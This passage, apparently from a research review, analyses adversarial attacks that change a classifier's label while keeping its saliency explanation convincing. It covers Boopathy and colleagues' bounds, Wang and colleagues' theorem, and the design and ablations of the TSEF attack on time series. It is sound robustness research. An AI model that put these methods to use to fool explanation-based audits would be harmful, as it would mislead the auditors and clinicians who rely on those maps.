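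A third reason the explanation may not change with the label is that the explainer typically explains the predicted class. Suppose the original class has a score of 5 and the target class a score of 2, with both scores zero at the baseline. If an attack swaps the scores, each class's own map must change by at least 3. But the user sees the original class's map before the attack and the target class's map after it. Both maps sum to 5, so completeness sets no minimum on the difference between them.

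### Comparing the maps of both classes

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, closed this last gap by following the maps of both classes. They were answering earlier joint attacks on images, including ADV². Zhang and colleagues had called the two aims "seemingly conflicting" but lost almost no attack success by pursuing both. Boopathy and colleagues objected that such attacks look easy because researchers measure the change in the map for a single class. An ordinary label attack suppresses the map for the original label $y$ and strengthens the map for the target label $y'$, so they averaged the two changes. With $A^c(X)$ for the map of class $c$, their measure is

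$$D_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \|A^{y}(\tilde{X}) - A^{y}(X)\|_1 + \|A^{y'}(\tilde{X}) - A^{y'}(X)\|_1 \Big),$$

and they proved that every successful attack satisfies

$$D_2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(X) - f_{y'}(X)\big) .$$

The right-hand side is half the margin by which the original class leads on the clean input.

The proof uses the sum bound twice. The map for $y'$ must move by at least the rise in the target score, $f_{y'}(\tilde{X}) - f_{y'}(X)$, and the map for $y$ by at least the fall in the original score, $f_y(X) - f_y(\tilde{X})$. Added together and rearranged, the two amounts come to

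$$\big[f_{y'}(\tilde{X}) - f_y(\tilde{X})\big] + \big[f_y(X) - f_{y'}(X)\big] .$$

The first bracket cannot be negative, because the target class wins on the attacked input. Dropping it and halving the rest gives the bound.

With clean scores of 5 and 2, the margin is 3, so $D_2$ must be at least 1.5. This minimum depends only on the clean input, so a larger perturbation budget does not lower it. The attacker can get close to it by bringing both scores to about 3.5, with the target class slightly higher. A confident wrong label changes the maps more, since swapping the scores completely moves each map by at least 3.

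The bound holds only for maps whose scores sum to the class score or to an increasing function of it, as they do in Integrated Gradients and CAM. The baseline score in Integrated Gradients doesn't matter if both inputs use the same baseline, because it cancels out. The bound also applies only to raw absolute differences between maps, so an attacker can still avoid it when the maps are rescaled or compared by rank.

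Boopathy and colleagues built a joint attack to see how far an attacker could reduce the discrepancy in practice. Its classification loss stops falling once the target class leads by 0.1, so extra confidence does not lower the loss further, as it would with cross-entropy. They searched for the smallest weight on this loss at which the attack still succeeded, so that reducing the discrepancy had the greatest possible relative weight. They ran the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and a reduced version of ImageNet, once for each discrepancy measure.

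The table gives the remaining discrepancy relative to the range of the original map. The slope shows how much the discrepancy changed as the budget grew from the smallest that allows a label change to 1.6 times that size. A flat slope means the extra budget hardly helped the attacker.

| Dataset | Explainer | Discrepancy, original class only | Discrepancy, both classes | Slope, original class only | Slope, both classes |
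|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CAM | 3.07 | 3.27 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10 | CAM | 1.95 | 2.50 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| Reduced ImageNet | CAM | 49.3 | 62.0 | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 6.36 | 6.79 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 4.95 | 4.98 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

For CAM, the slope was about a third as steep when the measure covered both classes. The single-class measure misses changes to the other class's map. In one photograph of a monkey that was altered to be classified as a fish, an attack that preserved only the "monkey" map changed the "fish" map more than plain PGD did.

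Adding the second class made little difference for Integrated Gradients, and almost none on CIFAR-10. The map for the original class was already hard to preserve. This matters for time series because Wang and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients, not CAM. Boopathy and colleagues have no Integrated Gradients result on ImageNet, where the attack would have taken more than 200 hours.

The discrepancies that attacks cause are also close to the lower bound given by the inequality, at least on these small networks. On CIFAR-10 the median discrepancy was 4.36 and the median bound was 3.54. On MNIST the medians were 9.82 and 8.11.

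If changing a label always changes the saliency maps, training a classifier to keep its maps stable should also protect its labels. Boopathy and colleagues tested this by penalizing map changes during training, without directly penalizing wrong labels under attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel, penalizing changes to the original class's map alone gave 6.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 6% for ordinary training. Penalizing changes to other classes' maps as well raised accuracy to 27%, compared with 17% for standard adversarial training. On MNIST, at the attack budget used in training, accuracy was 79% with the multi-class penalty, 12.5% with the single-class penalty and 89% with standard adversarial training.

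An auditor would find $D_2$ difficult to use because it compares the attacked input with its clean original, and a clinician who receives an altered heartbeat has no clean copy of it. The later attacks on time series do not contradict the bound. Wang and colleagues, who do not cite Boopathy and colleagues, compare one map per attacked series with a reference, so an attack can score well on their measure even if $D_2$ is large.

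### A step on every point

Wang and colleagues make a different argument, which does not need completeness and so can also cover mask-based explainers. It starts from the way PGD changes every point of the series at once. Let $d = T \times D$ be the number of points, and let the reference explanation $A'$ be 1 on a small region $\Omega$ and 0 everywhere else. The attacker takes a single prediction-only step that uses the whole budget,

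$$\delta = -\varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g), \quad \text{where } g = \nabla_X L_{\mathrm{cls}}(f(X), y') .$$

Their Theorem 4.1 gives a minimum for the attribution that lands outside the region:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \notin \Omega} |A_i(\tilde{X})|\Big] \ge c\,\varepsilon\,(d - |\Omega|) .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs, $|\Omega|$ is the number of points in the region, and $c$ is now a positive constant, not a class. Wang and colleagues call the result a "high-dimensional paradox" because more points make the label easier to flip but also add places where unwanted attribution can appear.

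The theorem makes three assumptions about a set $U$ of points outside $\Omega$. $U$ must contain at least a fraction $\eta$ of all the points outside $\Omega$ (this $\eta$ is different from the step size in the PGD formula).

1. Off-region sensitivity: the saliency of each point in $U$ responds to a step on all points, at an average rate of at least $\gamma > 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla A_i(X)^\top \mathrm{sign}(g)|\big] \ge \gamma .$$

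2. Bounded curvature: this rate does not change too fast along the step. For some constant $L$ and every position $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$|\delta^\top \nabla^2 A_i(X + t\delta)\, \delta| \le L \varepsilon^2 .$$

3. Small clean background: before the attack, the points in $U$ have little saliency, with $\mathbb{E}[|A_i(X)|] \le \beta_0$.

The proof begins with a single point in $U$. A Taylor expansion splits its new saliency into the old value, a linear change and a remainder:

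$$A_i(\tilde{X}) = A_i(X) + \nabla A_i(X)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top \nabla^2 A_i(X + \xi\delta)\, \delta ,$$

with $\xi$ somewhere between 0 and 1. In the worst case the old value and the remainder both work against the linear change. Subtracting them at their largest gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|A_i(\tilde{X})|\big] \ge \gamma\varepsilon - \beta_0 - \tfrac{L}{2}\varepsilon^2 .$$

The theorem then restricts the step size to the interval

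$$\frac{4\beta_0}{\gamma} \le \varepsilon \le \frac{\gamma}{2L} .$$

The lower limit ensures that $\beta_0$ is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/4$, and the upper limit does the same for the curvature term. At least $\gamma\varepsilon/2$ therefore remains at each point in $U$. $U$ contains at least $\eta(d - |\Omega|)$ points, and the other points outside $\Omega$ cannot reduce a sum of absolute values. The total is therefore at least $\eta(d - |\Omega|)\,\gamma\varepsilon/2$, which gives $c = \eta\gamma/2$. Because the reference is zero outside $\Omega$, the total absolute difference between the attacked map and the reference is at least this large.

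Some invented constants show the size of the effect. Let $d = 800$ and $|\Omega| = 30$, which are about the sizes in SeqComb-MV, a synthetic dataset with 200 time steps, four channels and two informative stretches of 10 to 20 steps. With $\eta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constant $c$ is 0.05 and the bound is

$$0.05 \times 0.1 \times 770 = 3.85 .$$

The reference explanation has a total mass of 30, so the guaranteed stray attribution is about 13% of that. The theorem applies only if the clean background averages at most 0.005 per point and $L$ is at most 1.

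This much stray attribution does not necessarily lower the alignment score. Suppose the attacked map gives each of the 30 reference points a score of 1 and each of the other 770 points a score of 0.005. The stray attribution totals exactly 3.85, but every reference point still ranks above every other point, so the AUPRC is a perfect 1. The theorem limits raw attribution and does not show whether maps spread enough to rank other points above reference points.

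The bound grows with the length of the series, but the reference can grow too. For PAM, Wang and colleagues use the top 10% of the clean map, or 1,020 of 10,200 points, as the reference. The same invented constants give stray attribution of 45.9 against a reference mass of 1,020, or 4.5%. The relative mismatch gets worse with length only if the highlighted event does not grow with the recording, as when a longer trace still contains a single abnormal beat.

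The sensitivity assumption already contains most of the result. It states that a fixed share of off-region points respond to the step at a fixed rate, and the proof multiplies this response by the number of points. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the response at a point would vanish only if contributions from many inputs cancelled exactly, which is unlikely. This makes a zero response implausible, but the growth with $d$ depends on $\eta$ and $\gamma$ staying the same as series get longer, which the argument does not show. The response may also depend on how the model was trained. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares training methods by the worst change in attribution that an adversarial search can find. A method that lowers this worst case could also lower $\gamma$.

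The curvature assumption is also stronger than it looks, because its left-hand side sums over all pairs of points, more than 100 million in a PAM sample. If these terms do not mostly cancel, $L$ grows with the size of the series and the interval of permitted steps shrinks. Plain gradient maps of ReLU networks, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as piecewise constant, do not fit the assumptions because the sensitivity is zero inside each piece and the second derivative does not exist at the jumps.

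The four-step classifier shows how restrictive the small-background condition is. Each of the three time steps outside the reference has a clean attribution of 0.2 and responds to the attack at a rate of 1, so the theorem covers only perturbations of at least 0.8, eight times the budget. The prediction-only attack still raised the off-region attribution from 0.6 to 0.9, so the effect can occur outside the theorem's conditions. When the background is large, the proof must allow for the perturbation shrinking the existing scores instead of adding to them.

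The theorem's most important limit is that it covers one step that ignores the map, whereas a joint attacker takes many steps and corrects the map along the way. Wang and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the explanation term would have to counteract the classification term at most points outside $\Omega$, and that this becomes harder as $d$ grows. However, the sensitivity that spreads attribution under a prediction-only step also gives a joint attacker a way to push it back, and a longer series gives the attacker more values to adjust. ADV² can change every pixel of an image, yet Zhang and colleagues found that aiming for the map of a randomly chosen class had little effect on how well it deceived the classifiers. Wang and colleagues nonetheless took the theorem as a reason to limit where an attack changes the series, and designed TSEF's mask and filter accordingly.

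## How the TSEF attack chooses where and how to alter the series

TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler) splits a joint attack into two searches, one for the part of the series to edit and one for the edit itself. Wang and colleagues released the paper in February 2026 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later that year.

The first search produces a mask $M$, a number between 0 and 1 for every point, where 1 means that the point belongs to the part to edit. (In TimeX, a 1 means that the explainer keeps the point.) The second search produces a filter $G$, which holds one factor for every frequency in every channel. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies, the attacked series is

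$$\tilde{X} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(M^* \odot X) \odot G\big) + (1 - M^*) \odot X .$$

The attacker cuts out the selected part, rescales its frequencies, converts it back and adds it to the rest. The filter minimises the same weighted loss as other joint attacks, computed on $\tilde{X}$. The mask $M^*$ minimises that loss on a different series, from which the selected part is missing:

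$$M^* \in \arg\min_{M}\ d\big(H(X'), A'\big) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(X'), y'\big), \qquad X' = (1 - M) \odot X .$$

Wang and colleagues present this as a two-level problem, with the mask search inside the filter search. The inner problem does not contain $G$, so its solution does not depend on the outer choice, as it would in most two-level problems. An attacker could therefore find the mask once and then learn the filter. The algorithm instead works in rounds. Each round takes the series from the previous round and learns a new mask from scratch, then a new filter, so earlier filters affect later masks through the altered series.

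SFAttack, the prediction-only attack that edits shapelets, also restricts which segments and frequencies it changes. According to *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025), it computes the shapelets for each class before altering any series. TSEF instead searches for segments in each series separately, and the saliency map influences which ones it picks.

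### Finding the part to edit

The attacker tests a segment of the series by setting its points to zero and measuring the combined loss on what remains. Wang and colleagues call a segment vulnerable if zeroing it out advances both aims the most.

In the four-step example from the earlier sections, the input is $(1.0,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$, the attacker wants label B, and the reference explanation puts all the weight on step 1. The table uses cosine distance for the map, cross-entropy for the label and a weight of $\lambda = 3$.

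| Suppressed steps | $z$ | Label | Share of step 1 | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | A | 0.625 | 2.45 |
| Step 1 | −0.80 | B | 0 | 2.11 |
| Step 2 | 0.40 | A | 0.71 | 2.78 |
| Steps 2 to 4 | 0.80 | A | 1.00 | 3.51 |

Suppressing step 1 erases the only step that the map should highlight, but the search still selects it because the gain on the label outweighs the harm to the map. With $\lambda = 1$, leaving the series intact would give a lower loss than any of these suppressions.

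Suppression tests only changes towards zero. Steps 2 to 4 fail the test because shrinking them pushes the score further into label A. Raising them would help flip the label, and both attacks that reached label B in the earlier example raised them. The filter can enlarge values as well as shrink them, so the mask search can miss points that the filter could have used.

Suppression is also a much bigger change than the final attack can make. In a heartbeat with a range of 2 millivolts, the mask search can reduce a peak from 1.5 millivolts to zero, but the attack budget allows a change of only 0.2 millivolts. Zero is not always a neutral value, either. In uncentred data, an accelerometer at rest reads about 9.8 metres per second squared along the vertical, so a zero there would mean free fall.

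The classifier's output on such a series may also be unreliable, as Liu and colleagues warn about the patched series in TimeX. This does limited damage here because it affects only which segment the attacker edits. The filter search measures its loss on the series that the classifier will receive.

### Keeping the mask small and connected

Without further terms, the mask could cover the whole series. Wang and colleagues therefore add a sparsity term and a connectivity term to the inner loss, each with its own weight. The sparsity term averages the penalty $k$ that TimeX++ applies to its own masks, which is zero when a probability equals the preset rate $r$:

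$$L_{\mathrm{spa}} = \frac{1}{TD} \sum_{t,d} k(M_{t,d}) .$$

For a point with probability $p$, the penalty $k(p)$ is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, which take the value 1 with probabilities $p$ and $r$ respectively, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues give $r = 0.3$ as an example. The penalty is then 0.36 at $p = 0$, zero at 0.3, 0.09 at 0.5 and 1.20 at 1, so the penalty for selecting a point with certainty is more than three times the penalty for leaving it out with certainty.

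Wang and colleagues justify the term as a limit on how much the mask reveals about the series. Let $m$ be a table of zeros and ones drawn with the probabilities in $M$, let $P(m)$ be its distribution over all series, and let $Q$ be any fixed distribution. The ratio inside the KL divergence splits into two factors,

$$\frac{P(m \mid X)}{Q(m)} = \frac{P(m \mid X)}{P(m)} \cdot \frac{P(m)}{Q(m)} ,$$

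and taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(m \mid X)\,\|\,Q(m)\big)\big] = I(X; m) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(m)\,\|\,Q(m)\big) .$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is at least the mutual information $I(X; m)$. The graph explanation method in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) samples edges in the same way and also uses a bound that holds for any $Q$.

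The choice of $r$ keeps the mask small. Limiting the mutual information would not be enough, because a mask that selects every point of every series is the same for all of them and so has zero mutual information. The penalty for that mask is still 1.20 per point, all from the second term on the right. Shrinking the mask below 30% of the points does not lower the penalty. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, which uses the same penalty, sets $r$ to 0.5 when the mask serves as an explanation and to 0.1 when it marks where to alter the series.

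The connectivity term penalises differences between neighbouring time steps in the same channel:

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = \frac{1}{TD} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (M_{t+1,d} - M_{t,d})^2 .$$

Before the division by $TD$, a single block of 20 selected points inside a series adds 2 to the sum, one for each end, while 20 isolated points add 40. TimeX++ uses absolute differences instead of squares. If the mask rises from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, the absolute differences add up to 1, the same as for a sudden jump, but the squared differences add up to only 0.1. TSEF's term therefore favours gradual edges, which produce ragged masks when sampled.

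The two penalties do not guarantee a compact segment. Both are zero for a mask with the value 0.3 everywhere, yet drawing from that mask selects 30% of the points at random across the whole series. A definite segment emerges only if the label and map terms outweigh the sparsity penalty in some places.

### Drawing a mask and updating it

At each step of the mask search, the attacker draws a table of zeros and ones from the current probabilities and suppresses exactly those points. For each point, the draw uses a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

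$$m = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \ln\frac{M}{1-M} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u} > 0 .$$

This condition is equivalent to $u > 1 - M$, so the point is selected with probability $M$. The rule has no useful gradient, because a small change in $M$ usually leaves $m$ unchanged. To compute gradients, the attacker replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth S-shaped curve, but the classifier and explainer still receive the series with the hard mask. This is called a straight-through estimator, and TimeX++ also uses one to train its masks. ADV² similarly smooths the ReLU slope only in the gradient calculation.

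The chain rule shows how the loss responds to the mask. Because $X' = (1 - M) \odot X$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_{t,d}} = -X_{t,d}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial X'_{t,d}} .$$

The mask's gradient at each point is proportional to the size of the input value there. If two points have values 2.0 and 0.1, and $\partial L / \partial X' = 0.5$ at both, their gradients are −1.0 and −0.05, so ordinary gradient descent would raise the mask 20 times as fast at the first point as at the second. TSEF uses only the sign of the gradient, so it raises the mask by the same amount at both points. Wang and colleagues call this amplitude-invariant and argue that it keeps tall peaks from dominating the mask.

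The proof covers only the label and map terms, which depend on the mask through $X'$. The sparsity and connectivity penalties depend on the mask directly, and their gradients do not scale with the signal. If these penalties add 0.1 to the gradient at both points in the example, the total gradients become −0.9 and +0.05. The mask then rises at the large value and falls at the small one, although the loss is equally sensitive to both. Amplitude can therefore still determine which points enter the mask. At a point whose value is zero, suppression has no effect, so only the penalties move the mask.

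### Filtering the selected part

Let $W = M^* \odot X$ be the selected part, with zeros everywhere else. For each channel, the discrete Fourier transform gives

$$\hat{W}_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_t\, e^{-2\pi i k (t-1)/T}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, T-1 .$$

Each $\hat{W}_k$ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave that completes $k$ cycles over the series, and its angle gives the phase, which sets where the wave's peaks fall. The value at $k = 0$ is the sum of the series, which is proportional to its average.

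The filter multiplies each $\hat{W}_k$ by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 0 removes the wave, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. For a series of real numbers, the values at $k$ and $T - k$ mirror each other, so the attacker gives both the same factor to keep the filtered series real. Wang and colleagues work with frequencies because scaling a wave changes a trend or a rhythm as a whole instead of changing scattered single points.

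The attacker does not set the factors directly. Each frequency has an unrestricted number $\theta_k$, and the factor is

$$G_k = 1 + \alpha \tanh(\theta_k) ,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 2. The function $\tanh$ keeps the raw direction between −1 and 1, and the scale $\alpha$ makes the change fit the budget. To find $\alpha$, the attacker computes the change in the series that the raw directions alone would cause,

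$$\Delta = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\hat{W} \odot \tanh(\theta)\big) ,$$

and divides 98% of the budget by its largest entry:

$$\alpha = \frac{0.98\, \varepsilon'}{\max_{t,d} |\Delta_{t,d}|} .$$

This step is necessary because modest changes to several frequencies can add up to a spike at one moment. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Take the segment $(0, 1, 0, -1)$ from a series with a range of 2, so that $\varepsilon' = 0.2$. The segment is a single wave, which appears in the transform at $k = 1$ and its mirror $k = 3$. If the raw direction for this wave is 0.5, then $\Delta = (0,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$ and

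$$\alpha = \frac{0.98 \times 0.2}{0.5} = 0.392, \qquad G = 1 + 0.392 \times 0.5 = 1.196 .$$

The filtered segment is $(0,\ 1.196,\ 0,\ -1.196)$, and the largest change is 0.196.

The full algorithm would then undo this edit. At the end of each round, it limits every point to the budget around its original value and to the range between the lowest and highest values of the original series. TSEF can therefore lower the highest peak of a series but never raise it. If a series has a range of 2 and contains both 1 and −1, those are its lowest and highest values, so the filtered peaks return to 1 and −1. A raw direction of −0.5 avoids this problem because it gives a factor of 0.804 and the segment $(0,\ 0.804,\ 0,\ -0.804)$, which meets both limits.

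With only one frequency, the rescaling cancels out the size of the raw direction. Increasing that size from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers $\alpha$ from 0.392 to 0.327, so the factor stays at 1.196. With several frequencies, only the relative sizes of their raw directions matter. Unless the range of permitted factors limits it, the largest change is always about 98% of the budget, even if a smaller change would have flipped the label.

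The limit on the factors matters where a series has small values. For the segment $(0,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ -0.1)$, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.96, which the limit reduces to 2. This changes the values by at most 0.1, half of what the budget allows. The doublings compound over several rounds, so a later round can use the rest of the budget.

Updates to $\theta$ also use only the sign of the gradient. The gradient for a factor grows with the magnitude of the wave it scales, so ordinary gradient descent would mostly adjust the strongest waves. Wang and colleagues call the sign update energy-invariant. It moves each $\theta_k$ equally far, but the effect on the series still depends on the wave's strength, since doubling a faint wave leaves it faint. They also treat $\alpha$ as a constant when computing the gradient, although it changes with $\theta$. In the one-frequency example, the true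 gradient is zero because the factor stays at 1.196, but their update generally still moves $\theta$.

### What the filter cannot do, and where its changes land

The filter multiplies each frequency component by a factor, so it cannot add a frequency that is absent. It can strengthen or weaken the single wave in $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, but it cannot add a faster one or raise the average level. If the selected part consists entirely of zeros, the filter cannot change it, whereas PGD could.

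The factors are also real and never negative, so they do not change the phase of any wave. The attacker can make a wave taller or flatter but cannot move its peaks in time by filtering that wave alone.

Cutting out a segment weakens both restrictions because the cut introduces frequencies. Suppose the mask selects only step 2 of the segment above, so that $W = (0, 1, 0, 0)$. A single spike contains every frequency at equal strength, so the filter can now adjust an average level and a faster wave.

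However, the filter no longer changes only the selected step. If the attacker raises the middle frequencies, $k = 1$ and $k = 3$, by 20%, the filtered part becomes $(0,\ 1.1,\ 0,\ -0.1)$. Step 2 changes by 0.1, and step 4, which lies outside the mask, changes by −0.1. The reason is that multiplying in frequency is the same as circular convolution in time:

$$\tilde{W}_t = \sum_{s} h_{t-s}\, W_s , \qquad h = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(G) ,$$

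where positions past the end wrap around to the start. For the factors $(1,\ 1.2,\ 1,\ 1.2)$, the result is $h = (1.1,\ 0,\ -0.1,\ 0)$. Every selected value contributes 1.1 times itself at its own position and −0.1 times itself two steps later. In a longer recording, an edit near the end can for the same reason change the beginning.

TSEF's frequency edits can change points outside the selected segments, although Wang and colleagues describe the attack as modifying only those segments. They acknowledge that frequency edits are "non-local in time" when they explain the rescaling, which also keeps changes outside the mask within the budget. If the factors vary smoothly from one frequency to the next, most of the change stays close to the selected points, but abrupt differences can spread it over the whole series. TSEF has a connectivity term for neighbouring time steps but none for neighbouring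 frequencies. Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the perturbation lands outside the mask.

This spread can help the attacker. In the four-step example, the mask search selected step 1, and the budget is 0.1 per step. Lowering step 1 alone by 0.1 leaves $z$ at 0.1, so the label stays A. But if we ignore the 2% safety margin, a filter that multiplies the average level by 1.2 and every other frequency by 0.8 turns $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$. After the attacker adds back the unselected steps, the series is $(0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.3)$, which is the full prediction-only step and has label B. Factors of 1.01 and about 0.863 produce the joint solution instead. Within one round, both edits reach label B only because the filter changes steps outside the mask.

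The counterfactual part of *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* has a similar design but a different purpose. Like TSEF, it finds a sparse mask and then alters the series to reach another label, but it penalises changes outside the mask and departures from the distribution of the training data. The paper presents these penalties as protection against adversarial noise. TSEF has neither penalty, and only its two limits on the values keep the attacked series realistic.

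### Removing the mask or the filter

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation study to test how much the mask and the filter each contribute. One version drops the mask and filters the whole series, while the other drops the filter and uses PGD to change the points that the mask selects. They tested both on two synthetic datasets, SeqComb-MV and LowVar. In SeqComb-MV, the class depends on rising and falling stretches in different channels. In LowVar, it depends on the average level and the channel of one unusually steady stretch. The table gives the alignment score (AUPRC) and the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier assigns to the target label.

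| Dataset and explainer | ASR, full | ASR, no mask | ASR, no filter | AUPRC, full | AUPRC, no mask | AUPRC, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV, TimeX++ | 0.789 | 0.491 | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.551 | 0.632 |
| SeqComb-MV, Integrated Gradients | 0.781 | 0.544 | 0.660 | 0.334 | 0.247 | 0.253 |
| LowVar, TimeX++ | 0.848 | 0.754 | 0.657 | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| LowVar, Integrated Gradients | 0.852 | 0.739 | 0.683 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.411 |

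The full attack does best on both measures in every row. On SeqComb-MV, removing the mask lowers label success more than removing the filter does. On LowVar, removing the filter lowers it more, though this result is less certain. With TimeX++ the gap on LowVar is 0.097, with reported uncertainties of 0.030 without the mask and 0.043 without the filter. Integrated Gradients shows the same order on LowVar, with a smaller gap. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the datasets differ.

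Neither the mask nor the filter is strong at changing labels by itself. Against TimeX++, plain PGD reached a success rate of 0.745 on SeqComb-MV and 0.846 on LowVar, higher than the versions of TSEF that used only one of the two. Restricting the attack to a mask or to a filter makes the label harder to change, and only combining them makes up for this.

The filter may do poorly without a mask because it can change the series only in limited ways. A channel with 200 time steps has only 101 independent factors, because the frequencies are mirrored, so the attacker can set about half as many values as with PGD. Filtering the whole series also preserves the phase of every wave in every round, except where the final limits cut off a peak. With a mask, the attacker filters a different fragment in each round, and adding the result to the rest of the series can shift the phases of the waves.

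If this is the reason, a mask could help even if it did not find vulnerable segments. A randomly placed mask of the same size would test this, but the study does not include one. It also does not remove the sparsity term, the connectivity term or the sign updates one at a time.

The test without the filter is similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues attribute the filter's benefit to coherent changes in trends and rhythms, but the filter also lets the attack alter points outside the mask, which PGD inside the mask cannot do. Removing the filter takes away both, and the study does not separate their effects.

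## The trade-off between a wrong prediction and a convincing explanation

A results table gives one pair of numbers for each attack, its label success and its alignment, which does not show how much alignment an attacker must give up to flip more labels. A frontier shows this trade-off by plotting the best alignment that any attack could reach at each level of label success, for a given perturbation budget.

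For a single series the label either flips or stays, so a finer measure is the lead of the target class over its strongest rival,

$$m(\tilde{X}) = f_{y'}(\tilde{X}) - \max_{c \ne y'} f_c(\tilde{X}) .$$

The frontier is then the smallest map distance available at each required lead $m_0$:

$$F_\varepsilon(m_0) = \min_{\tilde{X}} \big\{\, d(H(\tilde{X}), A') \;:\; m(\tilde{X}) \ge m_0,\ \|\tilde{X} - X\|_\infty \le \varepsilon' \,\big\} .$$

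At $m_0 = 0$, this is the constrained problem a joint attacker wants to solve. Raising $m_0$ removes candidates, so the distance cannot shrink, while raising $\varepsilon$ adds candidates and cannot increase the distance.

Over a test set, the attacker can also choose which series to flip. Suppose the best possible alignment on each of four heartbeats is 0.90 when the label does not matter. Forcing the target label lowers it by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20 on three of them, and the fourth cannot flip within the budget. An attacker who first flips the beats that lose the least alignment gets average alignments of 0.895, 0.8825 and 0.8325 at success rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, and no attack reaches 100%. Average alignment falls faster as the success rate rises because the beats that lose the most alignment are flipped last.

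In optimisation theory, a solution is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on every aim and better on one. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), which applies the idea to training, notes that no Pareto-optimal solution is best without a further criterion. For a joint attack, that criterion could be the auditor's tolerance, because the attacker needs only the target label and a saliency map that the auditor will accept.

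### What a weighted sum can miss

Minimising the explanation-alignment loss plus $\lambda$ times the classification loss can miss some points on the frontier. An example is a two-class problem with three attacked versions of one series, where the label flips once the cross-entropy falls below 0.69.

| Version | Label | Classification loss | Map distance | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | original | 2.0 | 0 | $2.0\lambda$ |
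| Q | target | 0.6 | 0.7 | $0.7 + 0.6\lambda$ |
| R | target | 0.1 | 0.8 | $0.8 + 0.1\lambda$ |

No version beats another on both losses, so all three are Pareto-optimal. An attacker who requires the label first and then improves the map chooses Q. Minimizing the weighted sum never selects Q, because Q has a lower sum than P only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5 and a lower sum than R only if $\lambda$ is below 0.2. As $\lambda$ increases, the minimum switches from P to R at about 0.42.

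On a plot of map distance against classification loss, each value of $\lambda$ corresponds to a straight line, and the weighted loss has its minimum where that line last touches the attainable points as it slides towards the origin. The line cannot reach into a dent in the frontier. The joint solution of the four-step example lies in such a dent, so no weight found it. A gradient search that stops early may still end in a dent, but the weighted loss does not have its minimum there.

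A fixed weight causes trouble even on a convex frontier. The minimum then lies where map distance rises by $\lambda$ per unit of reduction in the classification loss. Suppose that this rate, at the point where the label flips, is 0.5 for one series and 5 for another. With $\lambda = 1$, the attack pushes the first series past the flip, worsening its map to gain confidence it does not need, while the second keeps its original label. Wang and colleagues tune the loss weights on validation data for each dataset, so a single setting has to serve series with very different rates.

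In ADV², Zhang and colleagues give the label partial priority by running a fixed number of prediction-only updates, for example 400, before they switch on the joint loss. This warm start makes the search more efficient, but the joint loss can still undo the label change afterwards. Their attack on the MASK explainer prevents this with a confidence floor. Boopathy and colleagues got a similar effect with a classification loss that stops falling soon after the label flips.

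Other methods don't use a fixed weight. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) fools some classifiers while preserving the output of others, much as a joint attack changes the label while preserving the map. It moves the input in a direction that improves both groups of losses. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) likewise computes a joint descent direction for several objectives when attacking the ranking of features in a map. Such a search stops when no small step improves every objective at once. This can happen inside a dent in the frontier, but where on the frontier the search ends depends on its starting point.

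To cover the frontier more evenly, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) keeps a population of 50 candidate images and ranks them by whether other candidates beat them on both objectives. In its adversarial experiments, it chooses at random among equally ranked candidates so that the population does not converge on one type of attack. The method needs no gradients and no weight to balance the objectives, but it requires many evaluations and only approximates the true frontier.

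### The sweep of the classification weight

The most direct evidence on time series comes from an appendix in which Wang and colleagues fix the explanation weight of TSEF at 1 and vary the classification weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{cls}}$. On LowVar and SeqComb-MV, a larger weight raised the ASR and lowered all three measures of alignment. The size of the drop in alignment varied between the datasets. On SeqComb-MV, the AUPRC fell by only about 0.01 while the weight grew a hundredfold.

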